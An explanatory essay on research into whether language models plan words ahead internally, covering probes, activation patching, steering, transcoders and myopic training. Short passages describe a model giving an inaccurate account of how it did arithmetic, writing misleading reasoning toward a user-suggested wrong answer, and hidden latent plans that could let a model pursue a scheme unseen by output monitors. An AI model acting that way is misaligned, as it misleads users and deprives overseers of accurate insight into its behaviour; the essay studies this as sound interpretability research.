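# Do language models plan their words ahead, or explain them afterwards?

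## What would it mean for a language model to plan its words?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. This process doesn't require the network to plan beyond the next piece. Yet language models can write stories whose openings set up their endings, and rhyming verse whose lines make sense, which is hard to do if the rhyme affects only the choice of the last word.

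In research on this question, planning means that the network forms an internal representation of a later word, and that this representation affects the words before it. Unlike the everyday notion of planning, this one requires no intention or experience of choosing. The network might instead write without any such representation, or it might produce a purpose for its words only after writing them. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a rough understanding of how the network works.

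### How a model carries information forward

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far, and it gives the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of computation. Each token in the text has its own position, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which the layers update one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a channel through which the layers communicate, and call it the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result, so after L layers it is simply a sum:

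x_L = x_0 + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer L)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The numbers at each layer and position are called the model's activations there.

The residual stream has room for information about more than the next token. Elhage and colleagues put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also think that the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens. The design therefore allows the stream at the line break at the end of a verse to carry information about a rhyme that is due seven words later.

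Each layer does two kinds of work. Its MLP (a "multi-layer perceptron", a block of simple artificial neurons) processes information within a single position. Its attention heads move information between positions, and only from earlier ones to later ones. At position i, a head computes

output_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j, and j runs over the positions up to i. The matrix W_V determines what the head extracts, W_O determines how it writes the extract into the stream at i, and the weight A_ij sets how much position i draws on position j. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, illustrates the need for this with the text "Fido is a". The token "a" gives no reason to expect "dog". The forward pass has to fetch that reason from the position of "Fido".

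While a model generates text, a store called the key-value cache holds what the attention heads need from every earlier position, and each new forward pass reads from it. The cache could carry a plan that never appears in the text. For example, if the model forms a representation of a rhyme word at the end of a poem's first line, that representation remains available while the model writes the second line.

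An unwritten plan has to form in an early enough layer to be useful, as nostalgebraist explains. A layer can read only what the same layer stored at earlier positions. Early layers therefore receive only lightly processed results from earlier in the text, while late layers receive highly processed results but have little computation left to use them. Suppose a network needs thirty layers at the line break to get from the sound of the first line to a particular rhyme word. Later positions can then read that word only from layer thirty-one on, so only those layers can use it to influence the words in between.

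*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows directly that the cache can carry content that isn't in the text. The experimenters added a vector for a concept to a model's activations while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words of the first turn were the same with or without the injection, so only the cached activations could carry information about it. The probability of the answer "yes" rose from about 0.8% to 39.9%. Because the experimenters inserted the concept themselves, the result doesn't show whether models store their own plans in the cache.

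### What is fixed and what is random

Whether a language model is deterministic depends on which of two steps is meant. In the first, a forward pass computes probabilities for the next token, and the same text gives the same probabilities. In the second, the software chooses a token from those probabilities, usually at random, so a token with probability 0.6 is chosen about six times in ten. Users can turn off the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most likely token every time.

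In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen3 model at that setting. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A busy server processes requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Once the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

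Randomness enters a language model's writing only through the sampling of tokens. What the model represents at the end of a poem's first line, before it writes any of the second, depends only on the first line. Running the same prompt a hundred times produces the same internal state at that point each time, apart from rounding differences, even if the sampled second lines end in different words. The model may still be improvising, even though its computation is fixed. It can also follow a plan while its words are sampled at random, because the plan may make the words that lead to it more likely without making any of them certain.

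### Three accounts of one couplet

Much of this research goes back to a single couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the carrot.

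The model may improvise. It would write "His", then "hunger", then "was", each time choosing a word that continues the text well, with no representation of an ending that shapes the choice. The rhyme would affect its choice only after "starving", when attention brings in the sound of "grab it" along with the carrot and the hunger, and together these make "rabbit" likely. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the researchers expected to find this. But a model that improvises may reach the end of a line and find that no good rhyme fits. "Rabbit" fits after "like a starving", but almost no English word that rhymes with "grab it" fits after "His hunger was as deep as the".

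Alternatively, the model may plan. In that case, by the time it has read the first line, its activations contain a representation of "rabbit", which makes "like a starving" more likely because those words lead up to "rabbit". Here "rabbit" is a goal word, a later word that the model chooses earlier words to reach. The experiments favour planning for this model and this couplet, but we couldn't tell from the finished line alone, because the mention of a carrot makes "rabbit" likely with or without planning.

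The remaining possibility is an after-the-fact account, in which the model constructs a reason for its words once they are already written. When a reader asks why the line ends in "rabbit", the model replies that it wanted an animal to match the carrot. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by running two computations side by side, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

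The account in that case was wrong, but an account is after-the-fact if the model constructs it from the finished text alone, as any reader might, even if it happens to give the true reason. The wording doesn't show whether an account was constructed this way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* starts from the problem that no one can tell real introspection from confabulation, the invention of a plausible reason, through conversation alone.

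Different accounts can be true of different language models, or of the same model at different times. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised its answer to the same carrot line. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next. A model could also mix the two within a line of verse, choosing the rhyme early but not the filler words. It could explain its words after the fact whether it had planned or improvised them, so it might plan "rabbit" and still make up a reason for choosing it.

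### Two senses of "backward"

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts, forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a goal word at a position before the word is due. In backward planning, it uses that representation to produce the words in between. In the couplet, the model would plan forward by representing "rabbit" in its activations at the line break, then plan backward by using that representation to produce "like a starving".

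A model can do the forward part without the backward part. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" does not affect the choice of "is". In contrast, the natural continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun the model has not yet written, so a representation of "accountant" can affect the word before it.

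Hanna and Ameisen call it planning only if the model's representation of a goal word causes both the word itself and a context that licenses it, meaning one in which the word fits naturally. Maar and colleagues count any use of the representation in choosing the in-between words as backward planning, and they call it successful when those words make the goal word more likely. If a hidden representation of "rabbit" changed the line without making "rabbit" more likely at the end, Maar and colleagues would count it as failed backward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would not count it as planning.

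The word "backward" can be confusing here, because people also say that a model reasons backwards when it justifies something it has already written. In backward planning, the model works from the goal to the means, though the computation still runs from earlier positions to later ones. This happens before the in-between words exist and helps determine them. If the model was planning backward, removing the representation of "rabbit" at the line break would produce a different line. An explanation written after the poem can no longer affect its words, so removing the explanation would leave the poem unchanged.

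One case looks like both planning ahead and explaining afterwards. A user suggests a wrong answer to a question, and the model writes out several steps of reasoning that end at that answer. Maar and colleagues class this as backward planning, and they are right about the timing, because the model represents the suggested answer before it writes the steps, and the answer influences them. Readers naturally call this rationalising, which sounds like explaining afterwards. The steps mislead readers because they look like how the model found the answer.

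### Plans in activations and plans in text

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer, can also contain a plan in the ordinary sense, such as an outline, a list of steps, or a note that the next line should end in "rabbit". Maar and colleagues call such plans explicit and those in the activations implicit. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) call the implicit kind "latent planning" and stress that an observer who sees only the text will miss it. Hanna and Ameisen consider this a safety concern because a model might pursue a scheme without alerting whoever monitors its output.

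Written and unwritten plans also differ mechanically. Once a model has written "rabbit" in its notes, the word is an input token that enters at the first layer, so every layer at every later position can use it. If the model has only represented "rabbit" internally, the word is available only to layers after the one where that representation formed.

Some researchers doubt that a language model can do much planning without writing it down. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system which takes a constant amount of time for each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this argument also applies to unwritten plans, but reply that simpler, heuristic planning may be enough. People are generally poor planners and still plan ahead when they speak, and earlier programs produced passable rhymed verse with fairly simple methods. The reply seems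 fair for a couplet, but it gives less reason to expect that a network could work out a long proof or a plot in its activations alone.

Plans, written or not, differ in how far ahead they reach, how specific they are, and how firmly the model holds them. "Accountant" comes one word after "an", while "rabbit" comes a whole line after the line break, and a plan for a paragraph's topic would have to reach much further. A model might represent the word "rabbit" itself, or only a rhyme family, such as words that end in "-ight", and leave the exact word for later. In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "habit" and "rabbit" at the line break, which looks more like a shortlist than a decision. If random sampling then put an awkward word in the middle of the line, a model with a firm plan would steer back towards "rabbit", while one with a loose plan would end the line another way.

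## What evidence can tell a plan from improvisation?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for a line of poetry, and the two endings suit different words earlier in the line. For example, "like" leads more naturally to "a starving rabbit" than to "a powerful habit". But a preference for such words isn't enough to show planning, because a model that represents no ending could write them just as often. The evidence has to come from inside the network, and researchers disagree about how much of it they need.

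### Why finished text can't settle the matter

Let g be any fact about the text still to come, such as the last word of the line. The rules of probability guarantee that

P(next token | text) = Σ_g P(g | text) × P(next token | text, g)

where the sum runs over every value g could take. Each possible ending contributes its own probability, multiplied by the probability of the next token in lines that end that way.

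Take some made-up numbers. A model has written "His hunger was". Of the lines it might go on to write, 60% end in "rabbit" and 40% in "habit". The next token is "like" in half of the "rabbit" lines and in a tenth of the "habit" lines. Then

P("like") = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

One program could write these lines by picking an ending at random and then choosing "like" with probability 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the ending. Another could choose one word at a time from a table that lists only possible next words and their probabilities, not endings. After "His hunger was", the table gives "like" a probability of 0.34. If the table's probabilities are right, both programs write any given line with the same probability, so you couldn't tell from any number of finished poems which program wrote them.

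The program with the table would even appear to decide on an ending as it writes. Once it has written "like", the chance that its line ends in "rabbit" rises from 0.6 to 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88, but only because most lines containing "like" end in "rabbit". Whether a model that does have a goal revises it after sampling a word is a separate question, also about the model's activations.

The entries in such a table could come from human poetry. When poets choose a rhyme in advance, that choice affects the words they use in the middle of the line. A network trained on their poems could learn which words tend to follow a line like "had to grab it" without representing the rhymes those words lead to.

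The equation doesn't make the two methods equally easy, though. A table of every possible line would be impossibly large, and a real network has to compute probabilities for first lines it has never seen. Working out a likely ending first may be the simplest way to do that. Good lines for unusual rhymes therefore make planning more plausible, but how much more depends on what other methods the network could be using.

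*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes the same difficulty for decisions in general. Someone who watches an agent turn left at a junction can't tell whether it compared both paths, repeated a stored response or followed a local rule, because any alternatives it considered don't appear in its behaviour.

### What a probe can read

The simplest way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The experimenter runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation vector h at one layer and one position, and records a fact about the text the model writes next, such as the last word of the line. The probe learns to predict that fact from h. In its simplest form it computes softmax(Wh + b), and training adjusts W and b but leaves the language model unchanged. The experimenter then tests the probe on prompts it hasn't seen and compares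 it with a baseline. Researchers first used probes mostly to look for linguistic properties, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that work and its weaknesses.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of a continuation a single activation vector contains. The experiments used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", it writes "New York City". Pal and colleagues took the vector at "in" and tried to extract "York" from it as well as "New". One method was a linear probe. Another was to transplant the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and check whether "New York" appeared in the output. The most successful method replaced the unrelated prompt with ten artificial token vectors, trained to bring out as much of the continuation as possible.

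This last method identified the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another. Vectors from the middle layers worked best, while information about the immediate next token was clearest in the last layer. Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% where that confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

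Those figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Pal and colleagues tested it only at places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In the transplant experiments, they also supplied the real "New" before looking for "York". They didn't describe the result as planning, and they looked no more than four tokens ahead.

Ma and Rui trained linear probes on three models' continuations of general text, and accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In ordinary text, a linear probe seems able to recover at most the next few words from the activations at one position.

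A model could still hold broader information about its response, such as its length or topic. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for this in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and in their base versions, which had no training to follow instructions. They took activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict six things about the response:

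- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. Dong and colleagues trained them on 60% of the examples, used another 20% to choose the probes' settings, and tested the probes on the remaining 20%. The language models always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had a single response to predict.

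The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks, and their estimates of length and step count correlated with the true values. They did better on instruction-tuned models than on the base versions, and better on larger models within a model family. They also transferred between datasets, for example from one collection of maths problems to another, though with lower accuracy. Dong and colleagues treat a probe's success as sufficient for what they call response planning, and conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

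The six predictions differ in how closely they relate to planning. A probe that predicts a wrong answer may only be detecting that the question is hard, not a plan to answer wrongly. A probe that predicts response length may only be detecting the type of request, since a request for an essay leads to a longer response than a request for a date whether or not the model represents a target length. The multiple-choice task is a better candidate for planning because the probe predicts a specific choice that the model will state only after explaining it. The model may well have worked out the answer by the end of the question.

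Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response to predict the story animals and the correctness of answers. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model outlines the response, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall plan. But the dip could also have occurred because they trained the probes on activations from the prompt, and a model might store the same information differently halfway through a sentence.

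When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. The probes predicted the lengths far better, so they picked up information that the models could not readily report.

### Information that a model doesn't use

Hanna and Ameisen argue that a successful probe doesn't prove a model is planning. They imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations at 4 could easily predict the 10 and the 12 because the sequence follows a simple rule. The model only has to add two each time, so it doesn't need to plan ahead.

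Probes can read information that plays no part in what the model does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy give evidence for this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs for some of the networks. Tense couldn't help these networks with the task, because it never varied. The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense in the networks' representations of other sentences. In one comparison, the probe was right 82.8% of the time for the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% for one that had seen both. Guessing would have scored 50%.

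Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started a similar network with random word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. These networks were older and simpler than transformers, but transformers have at least as much room for information they don't need. A residual stream with thousands of numbers can carry traces of a story's setting, tone and subject, and a probe can find any of them.

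A probe may also infer the answer itself rather than detect one the model has already represented. A model's activations depend only on its input, so anything a probe finds in them is in principle recoverable from the prompt. If a story takes place at a pond, a probe that detects the pond can predict "duck" even if the model has represented no animal yet. Sion therefore argues that a probe should have to outperform classifiers given only the prompt or the model's visible choice.

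Sion tested whether a probe could identify a continuation that a model had not chosen. In these experiments, the model chose one of several paths in small symbolic worlds. On matched pairs of worlds, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only the text and the visible choice scored 0.195. A follow-up showed that a probe could succeed by elimination, because identifying the chosen path could be enough to reveal the unchosen one. In a redesigned test that ruled out this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1%, too close to 50% to count as a success.

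Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no representation of the other paths. A probe can miss information because it is too simple, looks in the wrong layer or has too few examples. Its failure is evidence against a plan only to the extent that the same probe, with the same amount of data, would have found a plan if there were one.

### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens to the text. Two common ways to do this are steering and activation patching.

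In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations. Maar and colleagues make theirs from averages. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they run the model on 85 first lines from each rhyme family and compute

s = 1.5 × (average activation for "pain" lines − average activation for "sick" lines)

at one layer and position. Topic, grammar and other differences between individual lines mostly cancel out in the averages, so s should consist largely of the difference in rhyme. They add s at a single token of a new "sick" line, either the last word or the line break, and let the model write on as usual. If the second line now tends to rhyme with "pain", something at that position can control a word that is still several tokens away.

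Activation patching uses real activations from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a question about where a model looks up facts:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one place with the saved ones.
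4. Check whether "Paris" has gained on "Rome".
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If "Paris" becomes more likely, the replaced activations carry information about the landmark, and the model uses it. The experiment can't reveal parts of the model that work the same way for both prompts, such as whatever makes the answer a place. To test for planning, the experimenter patches activations at the end of the prompt and checks whether a much later word changes.

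Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour of interest and another doesn't. Copying activations from the first prompt into the second tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activations are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, it remains when just one is replaced, so both look unnecessary. Some models also have backup components that become active when others fail. In one case they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

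A rhyme could easily have this kind of redundancy. If a model stores the rhyme at the line break but can also attend to "grab it", erasing the rhyme from the line break may change little. A failed patch is therefore evidence only about the place that was patched, and a plan may survive elsewhere in the network.

Patching can contradict what a probe suggests. Ma and Rui found several models in which a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but replacing those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme.

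Hanna and Ameisen tested Dong and colleagues' claim about story animals in the same way. They gave several models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories, and trained probes to predict the animal from activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues used, the probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and guessing among four animals would score about 0.25. The original finding therefore held for that model, though it was weaker for several others.

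Hanna and Ameisen then paired each story with another that had led to a different animal. They overwrote the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from the other story, in every layer at once. If that position held a plan for the animal, this should have transferred the other story's plan. But every model they patched wrote the other story's animal less than 10% of the time. In most cases the animal didn't change.

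The most likely explanation is that the model chooses the animal later, using details of the story at earlier positions, which the patch didn't change. The probe could have picked up some of the same details at the last token. Hanna and Ameisen note that the patch worked better on Llama-3 8B than on the other models, and that several representations might contribute to the choice, in which case an experimenter would have to change them all. Their experiment also covers only one of Dong and colleagues' six tasks. Dong and colleagues say that whether these representations influence the response remains to be investigated.

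### What shapes the words in between

Even if the patch had worked and turned a fox into an owl, Hanna and Ameisen would still doubt that the model had planned. In one story, a family is polishing a car when "a small, curious fox" darts into the garage. Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could write those adjectives before it represented any particular animal.

Their definition therefore has two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write the later word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context in which that word fits (backward planning). The word must come at least two tokens after the text the model has read, which rules out the next token, since every language model has to represent that in some form. Requiring the representation to cause the word rules out the model that counts in twos, unless someone finds a representation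 of the 12 that makes the model write it.

A planned word can shape an earlier word only if the earlier word's probability depends on which word is planned. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", "is" is about equally likely whichever city comes next, so an early representation of "Austin" can meet the first condition but probably not the second. In contrast, "an" is very likely if the next word is "accountant" and very unlikely if it is "bookkeeper", so a representation of the noun could influence the choice of article.

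To run such a test, researchers first have to find the representation. Individual neurons are a poor place to look, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed a tool for this. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one MLP layer with many more units, of which only a few are active at a time. From the MLP's input h it computes

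z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and then approximates the MLP's output as

W_dec z + b_dec

where f is a simple function that sets many of the values to zero. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real output and for using few active units. Each entry of z is a feature, and with luck it stands for a single concept. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. To label a feature, they look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens it makes more likely.

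The researchers next trace how the features affect one another. For a given prompt, they replace each MLP with its transcoder and add a correction for the transcoder's error, so that the output stays the same. They also hold constant how much each position attends to the others. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product that they can calculate exactly. The resulting graph might lead from "handles financial records" to a feature for "accountant", and from there to "an". To check this, they set the "accountant" feature to zero in the real model and see whether "an" becomes less likely.

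Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't show a feature changing which earlier words the model attends to, and a rhyme may depend on such a change. A transcoder may also lack a feature for something the model represents. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. These usually need fewer active features but take more computation to train. According to Maar and colleagues, training them takes days on an expensive processor, even for a model of modest size.

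When the context is a single word like "an", it is easy to check whether it fits the goal word. A whole line of verse is harder to check, so Maar and colleagues use a method they call regeneration. One of their examples is the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which follows a line ending in "brick". They delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model finish what is left. If it produces an "-ick" word more often than expected by chance, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely.

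Maar and colleagues count this as evidence of successful backward planning, but by itself it tests only the finished text. A model that had only learned which words are common in such lines would also pass. The test becomes much stronger when they combine it with steering. If they steer the model towards a new rhyme and the words in between then lead to that rhyme, a change in the activations has reshaped the line.

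Even then, it matters where they steer. The model stores what it has just read at the last word of the first line. Adding the "pain" vector there may make the model continue as if the user's line had ended in "pain", and it could then improvise the whole second line. The same problem arises for any representation of a sound like "-ain", which could be a goal for the next line or a record of the previous one. A representation of "rabbit" is less ambiguous because "rabbit" appears nowhere in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues therefore classify a case as "can't say" if the goal word is already in the prompt. They also use this class when steering reduces the output to nonsense.

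Their own definition of planning requires a feature that makes the later word more likely. Suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one word in between and remove the later word from the output. They call it improvisation if a feature for a later word has an effect only immediately before that word is due. They check only whether the words in between change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen ask whether those words suit the goal.

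The definitions lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose a model represents "Austin" at "Texas", and deleting the representation removes "Austin" but leaves "is" in place:

| Source | What has to be shown | Verdict on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A probe predicts something about the later text | Planning, if a probe can read it |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activations redirects the later word | Planning |
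| Maar and colleagues | A representation of the goal (forward planning) helps to produce the words in between (backward planning) | Forward planning only |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature removes the later word and changes the words before it | Not planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the later word and a context that licenses it | Not planning |

Hanna and Ameisen's definition works best for asking whether a model writes towards a word, because it requires evidence that the intended word influenced the words before it. But it excludes some early decisions that people might also want to know about. A model could settle on a verdict while reading a question, write three sentences that would have suited any verdict, and then announce its own. This wouldn't count as planning, because the sentences wouldn't depend on the verdict. The model would still have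 decided before it wrote a word, and a reader would have no way to tell.

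## Why would training on the next token produce planning?

During a language model's basic training, a program runs the model over existing text, checks how much probability it gave to each token that came next, and adjusts its parameters to raise that probability. This process includes no instruction to plan. If a model comes to represent "accountant" before it writes "an", it probably learned to do so because this improved some of its predictions.

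### How a later error reaches an earlier position

In training, the model reads a whole text at once and predicts the next token at every position. Its total error, the loss, is

ℓ = −Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t. At each position the model sees the true earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each parameter that would reduce the loss, and moves every parameter slightly that way.

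Suppose the text is the carrot couplet. The prediction of "rabbit" depends on the activations just before that word, and these depend, through attention, on the activations at the line break. A change in what the model computes at the line break can therefore reduce the error on "rabbit". Write θ_i for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the error on the prediction made at position j. The model uses the same parameters everywhere, so the full gradient is a sum over pairs of positions:

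∇ℓ = Σ_j Σ_{i≤j} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction, while those with i < j change what earlier positions compute so that later predictions improve. The terms with i < j could train a model to work out a rhyme at the line break even if the rhyme didn't help predict the first word of the new line.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The Future Lens experiments found that activations at one position often contain information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something now only because it will help later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful for later ones.

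To separate the two, they trained models with the cross-position terms removed from the gradient, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions and use any useful information there, but training never adjusts an earlier computation to improve a later prediction. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must matter.

They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

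y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

The model has to repeat x_n when the switch is off and add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of x_n doesn't help at position n, but it may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if its first layer computes one sine at every position and its second layer adds up the previous ten. Otherwise the second layer has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers at once.

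With ordinary training, the model learned the easy method. At p = 0.01, its scaled error was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 a model would score by always answering zero. Probes detected the sine of the current number in the ordinary models' first-layer activations. The model computed these sines even though about 90% of them (0.99 to the tenth power) are never needed when p = 0.01.

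The result was different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The average loss per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, mostly through breadcrumbs.

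The researchers also trained a new model to predict only the next token, giving it the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens had made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

Wu and colleagues tested models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that myopic training hurt performance more in the larger ones. They conclude that pre-caching starts to matter in larger models. But they had too little data to train from scratch, so they started with models that had already had ordinary training. Some of the difference may reflect how well each model adapted to the change. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

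In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that myopic training raised loss much more than it had in GPT-2, from 2.53 to 3.29 in tiny models trained on simple children's stories. Part of the difference may be because Wu and colleagues still let later errors adjust the matrices that extract information from earlier positions, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that too. Even so, probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in the ordinary and myopic models, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

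Rofin and colleagues describe another way a model can come to represent information it doesn't immediately need, which they call circuit sharing. Every position uses the same parameters, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others. They trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it represented even the squares that had no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than the squares that did. The training signal for representing those squares came from circuit sharing and pre-caching. A language model might similarly represent a rhyme at the line break only because it uses the same computation to find rhymes at the end of a line, where it needs them.

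They also examined Gemma 2 2B, removing its features one at a time and comparing each removal's effect on the next prediction with its effect on later ones. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens a few places further ahead. The maps relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions, which favours breadcrumbs as the source of short-range look-ahead in ordinary text.

A model can learn to plan through breadcrumbs, without pre-caching. In the "accountant" example, the noun influences the very next token, "an", so training the model to predict that token is enough to reward representing the noun early. The same applies to verse if the poet chose the rhyme first, because a good guess at the ending helps to predict the words that lead up to it. Pre-caching needn't involve a goal, since the sines are only intermediate results. The small gap in GPT-2 shows that the model gained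 little from preparing information with no immediate use, but it could still have represented later words that helped it choose the next one.

### A puzzle that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to plan at all. Their evidence is a puzzle called the path-star graph. Several separate paths of equal length lead out from a start node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then gives the start and a goal, which lies at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. For example:

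- Links: 2→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→2, 3→9, 7→5
- Start: 7
- Goal: 8
- Answer: 7, 5, 2, 8

The hard step is from 7 to 5. Two links leave 7, and to choose between them the model has to trace the path back from the goal, 8, to 2 and then to 5. From 5 onward, each node has only one outgoing link, so the model can just follow it.

Teacher forcing lets the model do well on almost every token without learning to trace anything. When the model has to predict 2, the training text has already supplied the 5, so the model only needs to find the link that begins with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

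Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the first step can still train it to trace paths, and the training signal from that step is weak. The model's prediction of that token doesn't improve until it combines several operations correctly. If it had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of 10,000 combinations might work, and a nearly correct one would score no better than a guess. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search takes time exponential in the number of steps.

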